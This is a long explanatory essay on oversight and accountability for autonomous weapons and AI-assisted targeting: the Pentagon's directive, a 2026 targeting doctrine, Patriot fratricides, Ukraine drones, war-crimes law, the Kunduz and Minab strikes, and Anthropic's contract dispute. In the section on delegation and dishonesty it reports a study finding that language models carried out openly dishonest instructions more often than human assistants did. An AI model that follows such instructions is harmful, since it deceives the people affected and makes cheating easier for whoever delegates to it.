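The directive's central requirement is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Tan, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. This is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles in mid-ocean needs less supervision than a drone over a village. But because the directive sets no minimum level of judgment, it is very difficult for a design to fail the requirement.

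Other parts set firmer requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch it off. Testers must try it under realistic conditions against an opponent trying to defeat it.

The directive also requires the Pentagon to minimise unintended attacks, but defines this as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure and does not make clear who would decide whether, say, 0.2 unintended attacks per mission is acceptable.

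Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 update. He told Breaking Defense that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon system and that the update was "not a major policy change".

### Approving a weapon, not a strike

For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires three senior officials to give approval twice:

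| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Equipment, training and procedures demonstrably allow for it |
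| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have measured performance under realistic conditions |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

These officials approve a weapon but not each attack it makes, and they may have changed jobs years before a commander sends it over a particular farm. They cannot know how many trucks will be on the road that day. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* makes a similar point about Lavender and the Gospel, Israel's targeting software. It argues that both could in principle pass a formal legal review of new weapons, because the problem lies less in their design than in how the army uses them.

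The officials' approval covers only the kinds of mission, surroundings and target they considered, and a substantially different version needs a new review. If they had approved the drones for attacking warships at sea, the brigade would need a new review to have the software altered to attack trucks.

Four kinds of system do not need this review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode
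2. supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against urgent or massed attacks
3. supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
4. weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The first exemption depends on how a military intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Tan describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. A military that planned to use such a drone only with an operator making that decision could treat it as semi-autonomous, even though the drone would already have the software to attack without one.

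The second and third exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. They can still allow a weapon to kill people, because an attacking aircraft counts as equipment even with a crew inside.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and the provision sets no expiry date for waivers. Waivers make sense because a force under attack by a new kind of drone swarm cannot wait for two rounds of review in Washington. But war is also when commanders are most likely to use a weapon in places where it has not been tested.

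The public has little evidence of how the review works in practice. As of 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created the process, no weapon was known to have been through it, according to a report to Congress cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). A Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or perhaps officials had classified every candidate as exempt. Tan finds no reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, and no Pentagon statement that it hasn't.

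The quality of the approvals depends on the tests behind them, and the three officials, however conscientious, cannot make up for missing tests. The directive gives the Pentagon's operational testing office the job of judging whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Hegseth cut the office's staff roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

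### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new version of the targeting manual whose 2018 edition sets out the six steps from "find" to "assess". Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported on them in June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, attributes the phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" to Bloomberg's report. The doctrine reportedly describes these systems as an evolution from those with a human in the loop.

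Wondrasek takes this to mean that people will move from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI has initiated, but the phrase does not go that far. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, also relaying Bloomberg, writes that AI could start certain stages of the targeting process under a person's supervision. "Actions" could include sending a drone for a closer look, opening a file on a possible target, or firing. If a monitor misses a mistake in the first two, the force wastes some fuel or an analyst's time and somebody can still refuse the attack, whereas a missed mistake in firing can kill people. Only the full text could show which actions the Joint Chiefs meant.

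A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, which fits Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would always decide what to shoot. Both statements could be true of the systems in use in 2026 while the doctrine prepares for later ones. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's AI chief in 2024, was more candid about the direction. He told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to have "a human in the loop for every autonomous decision", but said someone would always be accountable.

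The new doctrine does not remove the need for senior review. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that attacked by itself while a person monitored it would be a supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need both sets of approvals or a waiver unless a listed exemption applied. The directive does not cover software that only starts a search or proposes a target, because that software is not a weapon.

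The monitor also needs enough time to check each warning. If a drone gives ten seconds' warning before it attacks, one person can perhaps check that warning properly. When three drones give warnings at once, that person has about three seconds for each. A drone that attacks unless someone objects in time could attack because the monitor was distracted, so it should hold its fire on ground targets if the monitor does not respond.

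### What automated defences have done

Automated air defences have the longest record of attacking within limits that people set. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's automatic identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to respond, and they fired, killing both airmen.

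A British inquiry later found several causes, including the computer's very broad description of an anti-radiation missile. It was broad because the designers, working long before the crew came on duty, had based it on the many types in use around the world. A narrower description, based on what Iraq was known to have, might have excluded the Tornado.

Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A superior had reportedly ordered the crew to ready their launchers, but not to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready, so the order to prepare had in effect authorised an attack.

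Crews who had learned to trust the automatic mode also had little chance of catching its mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that crews had no way to challenge the sensor readings once conditions no longer matched the assumptions built into the system.

As with the trucks on the farmland, non-targets far outnumbered targets, so even rare errors were serious. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while the Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a tiny error rate, although many of those flights never came near a battery. But two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

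In a less deadly failure during the 1991 Gulf War, an automatic gun on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and some rounds hit the Missouri. But leaving such a gun off can also be dangerous. The USS Stark's automatic gun was on standby when Iraqi missiles struck the ship in 1987. If a person must approve each shot separately, a ship may have no defence against a missile that arrives within seconds.

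This record gives limited support for autonomous attacks on the ground. Air defences protect a known place, usually against fast objects with few civilian lookalikes, and a crew can switch them off. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that engineers could trace why the older systems failed. Nobody can reliably predict how modern image recognition will behave in conditions its training did not cover. Using it in towns would extend autonomy to a harder task with less predictable software.

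### Autonomous attack in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links that drone pilots depend on. Software can guide a drone through the last part of its flight after the link fails. If the pilot has already selected the target, the drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition. If the target has driven away and the drone looks for another, it is autonomous, though the two cases may differ by only a few seconds of flight and one software setting.

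Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, combined human and automated targeting. Tan reports that the drones could adjust their course after losing contact, identify and rank targets with their own cameras, and detonate automatically on impact. Operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The operation is therefore good evidence that software can complete an attack that a person has chosen.

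Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles until it attacks, and says Russia began deploying it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate, but it also has better access than most to the wreckage. Even so, evidence that the drone can select a target does not prove that it did so in any particular attack.

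An older and weaker claim concerns Ukrainian drones. Wondrasek relays an account that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, a small swarm of them cut its communications and then chose and struck targets without human input. Nobody has confirmed it, and Kyiv denies fielding such systems. Wondrasek concludes that no fully autonomous lethal attack has been publicly confirmed anywhere. In 2021, a United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operators, but its manufacturer disputes that it was fully autonomous.

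Arguments over whether a weapon chose its own target are likely to continue, because the damage looks the same as when a person chose it. Investigators would need the drone's log, which may burn with the drone, or the operator's recording, which armies rarely release. Autonomous attacks may therefore already have happened in Ukraine without anyone outside the units involved being able to prove it.

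### Control or command

Many governments want *meaningful human control*, a standard that requires people to keep enough understanding and power to intervene that the decision to use force remains theirs. Official wordings differ. According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which are as open to interpretation as the American phrase.

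Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, a group of researchers in Australia, argue in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that control is the wrong model because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage the machines' every move. They propose that officers treat an advanced system more like a subordinate unit. This draws on *mission command*, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result they want and the risk they will accept, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result.

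The brigade's orders would differ under the two models. A commander who insisted on control would limit the attack to the 10 square kilometres and the two hours, and would want a way to stop the drones. A commander relying on command might tell the system to end the rocket fire on the river crossing by noon while keeping the danger to civilians low. If a launcher drove 200 metres outside the original area, a system given that order might follow it. That could save soldiers' lives at the crossing, but it could also take the drones into a village where the commander's estimate of 0.5 trucks per square kilometre no longer held.

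Mission command depends on trust, and Australian doctrine bases trust partly on competence at the task. Tests can measure a machine's competence. But an officer also trusts a lieutenant to query a confusing order, to notice when its purpose no longer applies, and to refuse it if obeying would be a crime. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to the question of whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

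They are right, though, that direct control can exist only on paper. An officer who confines well-tested drones to a valley for an hour, after checking that it is empty, does more to determine who dies than one who spends 20 seconds approving a name.

The two models can be combined if software may tighten the limits but only a person may loosen them. A drone could then stop early, skip a truck that might not be a target, or return when fog came in, all without approval. It would need a new decision from someone who knew what was outside the area before it could follow a launcher there, so it would have to let the launcher go if the radio link were jammed.

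## Holding someone responsible after a wrongful strike

Suppose the drones searching for launchers across the river hit a hay truck and kill its driver. His family may want an explanation, money to live on, or somebody punished. Lawyers treat these as separate matters, and the family may get one without the others.

### Who can be guilty of a crime

Anyone who orders or commits a war crime is personally liable for it, whatever their rank. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers intentionally attacking civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. In a case like the boat strike of September 2025, a prosecutor would start by establishing what each official ordered and knew.

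Command responsibility can hold superiors liable even if they gave no criminal order. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to ensure their troops know the law, to prevent breaches and to act against those who commit them. Under Article 86, superiors are responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew about it, or should have known from the information they had, and did not do everything feasible to prevent or punish it.

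Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes this a basis for criminal conviction. Prosecutors must prove five things about a military commander:

1. Forces under the commander committed a crime listed in the statute.
2. The commander had effective control over them.
3. The commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known.
4. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, punish it or report it.
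5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The test is more lenient for civilian superiors. Ministers who did not know of the crimes are liable only if they "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" those crimes. A general could therefore be convicted for inattention that would not make a minister liable, unless the minister was in effect acting as a military commander.

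Convictions are rare. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, of crimes his militia had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not allowed for the difficulty of controlling troops in another country. The court can try nationals of non-members, including the United States, Russia and Israel, for crimes committed on a member's territory, but in most cases only the attacker's own military justice system is likely to act.

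Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If an analyst honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the analyst has committed no crime, so the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. Software cannot commit a crime either. When a program picks the wrong target, prosecutors have to ask what the commander did personally, such as sending drones over a busy road or ignoring a test report.

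### Why an honest mistake is usually no crime

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

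An older case shows how far this can protect an officer who was wrong. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops burn homes across northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on that charge, finding that he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary.

The result depends on the approver's state of mind. If the building turns out to be a school, the possibilities are roughly these:

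| What the approver knew | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Knew it was a school in use and chose to hit it | War crime |
| Saw a serious risk that it was a school and attacked anyway (*recklessness*) | War crime on the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of Protocol I, but harder to prove at the ICC |
| Missed signs that a careful officer would have noticed (*negligence*) | Usually no war crime, but possible discipline or a lesser charge under national law |
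| Checked carefully and was still wrong | No crime |

In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near the Afghan city of Kunduz. The bombs killed as many as 100 people, many of them civilians who had come to collect fuel. German prosecutors dropped their case against Klein the next year because he had believed that only insurgents were there. The army later promoted him to general, and Germany paid affected families $5,000 each without admitting liability.

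The same test applies to a minister, a targeting board and a captain who relies on software, but software changes what counts as reasonable. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who says investigators of a mistaken strike should ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. An officer who knows that a program does badly in snow but accepts its answer in a blizzard has a poor defence. If nobody told the officer about the problem, the defence is better, and the fault may lie with whoever kept the test results.

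### What the state owes

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Protocol I makes a warring party responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for breaches if the case demands it. The hay-truck driver's family would have to show that the attack broke the law and find a court willing to hear them, but they would not need to show that any particular officer meant harm.

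Some courts are willing to rule on whether a strike was lawful. In 2022 a district court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully when it bombed a walled farmhouse in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not adequately explained why it considered the farmhouse a military target. American judges are more reluctant. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by relatives of two Yemenis killed in a drone strike, reasoning that such decisions belong to the elected branches of government.

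### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, described the moral version of this difficulty in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

Thompson would judge each official individually, asking whether their act or omission contributed to the harm and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He was sceptical of familiar excuses, such as "I only gave advice" and "someone else would have done it". He rejected simply blaming whoever is at the top, because he thought this often becomes a ritual in which a leader takes responsibility in public and suffers nothing for it. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that treats the clerk who objected the same as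 the clerk who didn't care.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a good test of Thompson's approach. The officer who located the building, the people who kept the databases and the reviewers all contributed to the error. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, including managers, but praised the officer who had telephoned to query the target. This was a fair attempt to judge individuals by what each had done, as Thompson wanted, so blame can be assigned even when many people contribute to an error.

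But the method can leave much of the harm unaccounted for, even after everyone has been blamed for their share. If 12 people each skipped a small check, a fair investigator would give each a mild reprimand, which would look absurd as the only response to a destroyed school. In later work, Thompson proposes making someone responsible in advance for the design of the process, including the chance that small lapses will add up. A senior officer who set up that process and let the 12 people work from an unchecked database has done something worse than any of them.

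### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, made a parallel argument about machines in *Killer Robots* (2007). He assumed that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagined an autonomous weapon that learns from experience and does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and he considered three candidates for blame.

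The programmers may have warned the buyers that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and a machine that learns will do things they did not predict. The commander ordered the attack but did not choose the target, and Sparrow argued that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it. The machine chose the target, but nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. He compared the machine to a child soldier, who is too immature to blame but not fully under adult control. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

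The argument is valid if a weapon's behaviour is unpredictable and every wrongful death must have a culprit, but both conditions are open to doubt.

*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives the usual reply to the first: present weapons are tools that a person decided to use, so that person is a better candidate for blame than the tool. The entry accepts that this can seem unfair when the machine does something nobody predicted.

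Much of a machine's behaviour that is unpredictable in a single case is predictable over many cases. The brigade commander in the earlier example could expect about one wrongful attack in every five missions, so the destruction of a farm truck should not be a surprise. A commander who doubled the search period without asking how that changed the risk is at fault, and so are testers who hid the software's tendency to misjudge one model of truck. Sparrow's gap then covers only errors that no reasonable test would have revealed. Armies already face such errors when a missile's fin breaks in flight.

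Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller attacked the second condition in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argued that the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that regulators should control its design accordingly. People accept similar reasoning about bridges, and don't consider an engineer who met a sound standard a killer if a freak flood brings the bridge down. The comparison is weaker for the driver of the hay truck, who got no benefit from the drones and never agreed to the standard.

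A military can also assign responsibility by role before anything goes wrong. One named person could answer for the test data, another for the description of the target, and the commander for the area and the time. This works only if each role comes with the power to do the job. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer with 90 seconds to review a strike and no right to refuse it would be in that position.

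### Compensation without blame

States could compensate victims before these arguments are settled. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons without anyone having to prove intent. The state chose to use the weapon and has the money, so it should pay for the mistakes.

Governments already pay compensation in some cases while denying liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The settlement took almost eight years and a case at the International Court of Justice.

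If payments are meant to change behaviour as well as help families, the amount matters. The 200 drone missions in the earlier example killed about 80 people by mistake. The United States paid $6,000 a death after the Kunduz hospital attack. At that rate, the 80 deaths would cost $480,000, less than the price of one Tomahawk missile. At $300,000 a death, the total would be $24 million, enough that budget officials would ask why the software kept attacking trucks.

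Compensation alone is not enough, because a rich state could treat payments as the price of careless attacks, and a family may regard a cheque without an explanation as an insult. States should therefore pay early, and payment should not end any investigation.

### Whether expecting to answer changes the choice

All these arguments assume that people take more care when they expect to answer for what they do. Psychologists have tested that assumption, though never with real strikes.

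Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a usually reliable computer that monitored the same gauges and told them what to do. In the first experiment, published in 1999, these students noticed 59% of the events the computer missed, while students without the computer noticed 97% of them.

*Accountability and automation bias* (2000) reports an experiment in which some students were told beforehand that they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying too much on an automated aid. Making students accountable for other things, such as their speed, did not help in the same way. This matters for targeting analysts whose superiors count how many targets they produce, because those analysts are accountable for quantity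 rather than accuracy.

The effect may be weaker in professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar study with 25 airline pilots in 1998, telling pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for checking the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, since careful pilots may be the ones who feel responsible. Several pilots also remembered warning signs that had not been there, which is a reason not to rely on an approver's memory after a strike.

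A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock helps to explain such mixed results. Accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares how they decided and whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants tend to supply it. A colonel who expects to answer to a general who wants more strikes may therefore become less careful.

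Orders also affect how much people feel that an action is their own. Emilie Caspar, Julia Christensen and colleagues tested this in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Women took part in pairs, and one could press a key to give the other a painful electric shock in return for five pence. In some rounds she chose freely, and in others an experimenter told her what to do. A tone followed each press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and she guessed the delay. People usually judge the gap between an action and its effect to be shorter when they feel they caused the effect. The women judged the gaps to be longer under orders, which suggests that their actions felt less like their own.

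Participants' guesses at the delay between an action and its effect are an indirect measure of their sense of agency, and psychologists disagree about how much they reveal. In a later study by Caspar and colleagues (2022), some participants ordered a shock and others passed the order on. Those who gave the order had no stronger sense of agency than those who passed it on, whether a person or a robot delivered the shock. If that holds for officers, the formal approver in a long chain of command may feel little more responsible than the clerk who forwards the file. Naming one approver would then not be enough to produce the feeling of responsibility that advocates of a single decider rely on.

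Delegating to software can make dishonesty easier too. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, by Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025), reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants reported the results of dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 5% cheated when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 25% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting. When they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, more than 80% were at least somewhat dishonest. Language models also carried out openly dishonest instructions much more often than human assistants did.

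A commander who asks a system for more targets never has to tell anyone to accept weaker evidence. Someone who cheats for small sums online by turning a dial towards profit likewise never has to tell anyone to lie, though that is a long way from approving an air strike. An order to software should therefore state the evidence cut-off as a number and name the person responsible for it.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

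On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, had given its coordinates to the military.

US Central Command's investigation found that the gunship took off early to help troops thought to be in danger, so its crew left without a full briefing or the no-strike list. Its data link then failed. The intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had captured, about 400 metres from the hospital. After the crew moved away to avoid a possible missile, the coordinates they entered pointed the sensors at an empty field. They looked for a building that matched the description they had heard over the radio and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its planned orbit, the sensors pointed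 to the correct building, but the crew relied on the description instead and kept the hospital as their target.

The special forces commander on the ground authorised the attack without being able to see the target. A minute before firing, the gunship's crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it. MSF began telephoning about 12 minutes into the attack. By the time the headquarters realised the mistake, the gunship had stopped firing.

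Central Command published its findings in April 2016, nearly seven months after the hospital strike. It disciplined 16 people, including a general, whereas the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike of 2021. One officer lost his command and others received letters of reprimand, counselling or retraining, but nobody faced a criminal trial. General Joseph Votel said that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but that this was not a war crime because none of them knew they were firing on a hospital.

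MSF said the punishments were out of proportion to the deaths and asked for an independent inquiry, which the United States did not accept. Votel's position is legally defensible if recklessness is ruled out. It is harder to see why negligence that killed 42 people led to no charge, since American military law makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence. Still, the public learned from the American inquiry what sequence of errors occurred, how many people were disciplined and the reason given for not prosecuting.

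### The Minab school, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. No final count of the dead exists. Iranian state media reported 168 killed. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 deaths in this strike and another that killed 22, so its minimum for the school is 156. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, also gives 156 and says 120 were children.

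The main error is fairly clear, although the account of it comes largely from unnamed officials. American records still treated the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base less than 100 yards away. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), satellite images show that the school was inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that nobody saw the note because the computer systems were not connected.

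Another account is more damaging to the commanders. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, reported for CNN that the databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed them and approved strikes anyway, for what two sources called "expediency". Both accounts can be true, because an automatic warning about old intelligence is different from a note about one building. The warning might have led somebody to the note.

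Nobody has publicly identified who approved this strike. The sources refer only to senior commanders, which may mean several people who approved different parts of a list.

The role of AI is also unsettled. US forces used the Maven software to help choose targets that day, but that does not show it proposed the school. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people. By November, O'Connor was listing overreliance on AI among the causes given in media reports. Central Command declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI was involved. These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because if a program displayed an old record and a person dismissed the warning attached to it, either could be blamed in a headline. A human staff working from the same record could have made the same mistake in 2003, though with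 fewer targets that day they might have had time to look at a recent photograph.

Lyngaas reports that the Pentagon considers the operator and the chain of command responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. That formally closes Sparrow's responsibility gap, but it does little for the victims' families until somebody identifies which operator and which part of the chain were responsible.

The legal argument depends on recklessness. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. That rules out a stray missile, but the attackers could still have mistaken the school for a naval building. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report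 on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, writes that the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is a strong claim against the state, because Washington chose when the war began and the school had been separate from the base for about ten years, but it is not enough to convict an individual. If the approver saw a warning about this building and ignored it, there is a good case for recklessness. If the approver dismissed warnings on hundreds of targets with one click, they took a serious risk without knowing which targets it concerned, and lawyers could argue for or against recklessness. If a subordinate had already removed the warnings, the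 approver may have been merely careless, or not at fault.

Investigators could find out which of these happened, and may have done so already. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. A general from outside Central Command then led a separate inquiry and submitted a report in April. Cohen found in July that Central Command was still holding the report, that only a handful of officers could read the interviews, and that nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. One official replied that the inquiry replaced that stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

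| | Kunduz | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | A building the Taliban had captured | A Revolutionary Guard naval base |
| Main error | The crew picked the wrong building that night | Records had been out of date for years |
| Approver | Identified by role | Not identified |
| Findings | Published after nearly seven months | Unpublished after nearly nine |
| Discipline | 16 people | None announced |

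The delay is unjust to the families and also does practical harm. Commanders were still attacking Iran in July, and those who could not read the interviews could not learn from them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk, with a person or a machine, is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

### What a strike record has to hold

An inquiry can assign responsibility only if somebody kept the evidence. A useful record would contain at least five things.

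1. **The approver.** It should give the name, the time and the rule that allowed this person to decide, along with anyone who lifted a restriction. "Senior commanders" is not an entry that an investigator can question.
2. **The evidence shown.** Staff should save the images and reports as they appeared on the approver's screen, with their dates. Evidence that sat unread in another database belongs in a separate part of the file, because the law judges people on what they knew or should have known.
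3. **The software version.** This includes the settings, the cut-off and the program's actual output. A language model may answer the same question differently the next day, so running it again is no substitute for saving what it produced.
4. **The advice.** The lawyer's opinion and the collateral damage estimate should go in before the strike, when nobody knows how it will turn out.
5. **The dissent.** This covers objections, telephone calls and automatic warnings, with the name of whoever overruled each one and the reason.

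The fifth item could show whether the Minab strike was reckless or an honest mistake. The second item would show that the Kunduz crew's headquarters had both the coordinates and the no-strike list.

Automated records have an advantage over witnesses because they don't depend on anyone's willingness to report a comrade. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Automated records can still mislead if the people under investigation can edit them, so each entry should be copied immediately to storage outside the command that carries out the strikes.

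Keeping these records would add little work, even if officers object that it would slow them down. Most of the information already passes through a computer, which can save it automatically. If each strike's file took up 100 megabytes, 1,000 strikes would fill 100 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. Officers would only have to write a sentence explaining why they overruled a warning, which is little to ask of someone attacking a building that the system has flagged.

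The better objection to publication is that lawyers and analysts will hedge their advice if they expect it to appear in a newspaper. Investigators and a few cleared legislators could see the full file, while the public gets a summary on a fixed date. An officer outside the chain of command should decide what to remove for secrecy and give a written reason for each removal.

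## Deciding who sets the limits on automated force

A rule that a person must approve each strike, or that software must record its recommendations, is useful only if somebody can make the military follow it. That could be the defence department itself, the president, the legislature, a group of states acting by treaty, or the company that supplies the software. In 2026 each of them tried to set or remove such limits.

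### "Any lawful use"

Defence departments usually write the rules on automated force themselves. They know what their weapons can do and what an enemy may soon field, and they can change a directive without waiting for a vote. They can also enforce the rules, because they control officers' orders and the money for new weapons. But the same secretary oversees both the officials who want a weapon quickly and those who are supposed to hold it back until it works.

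On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. The phrase covers a great deal, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and the 2023 directive only requires senior review for most of them. A supplier that accepted the term would be relying on rules that the Pentagon could rewrite or waive.

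### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, says the company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

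Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

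Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. A developer knows some of its model's faults better than a customer does, and companies often refuse to sell a product for a purpose they consider unsafe. The surveillance clause was stricter than the law, which lets American agencies buy some personal data without a warrant. AI could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people.

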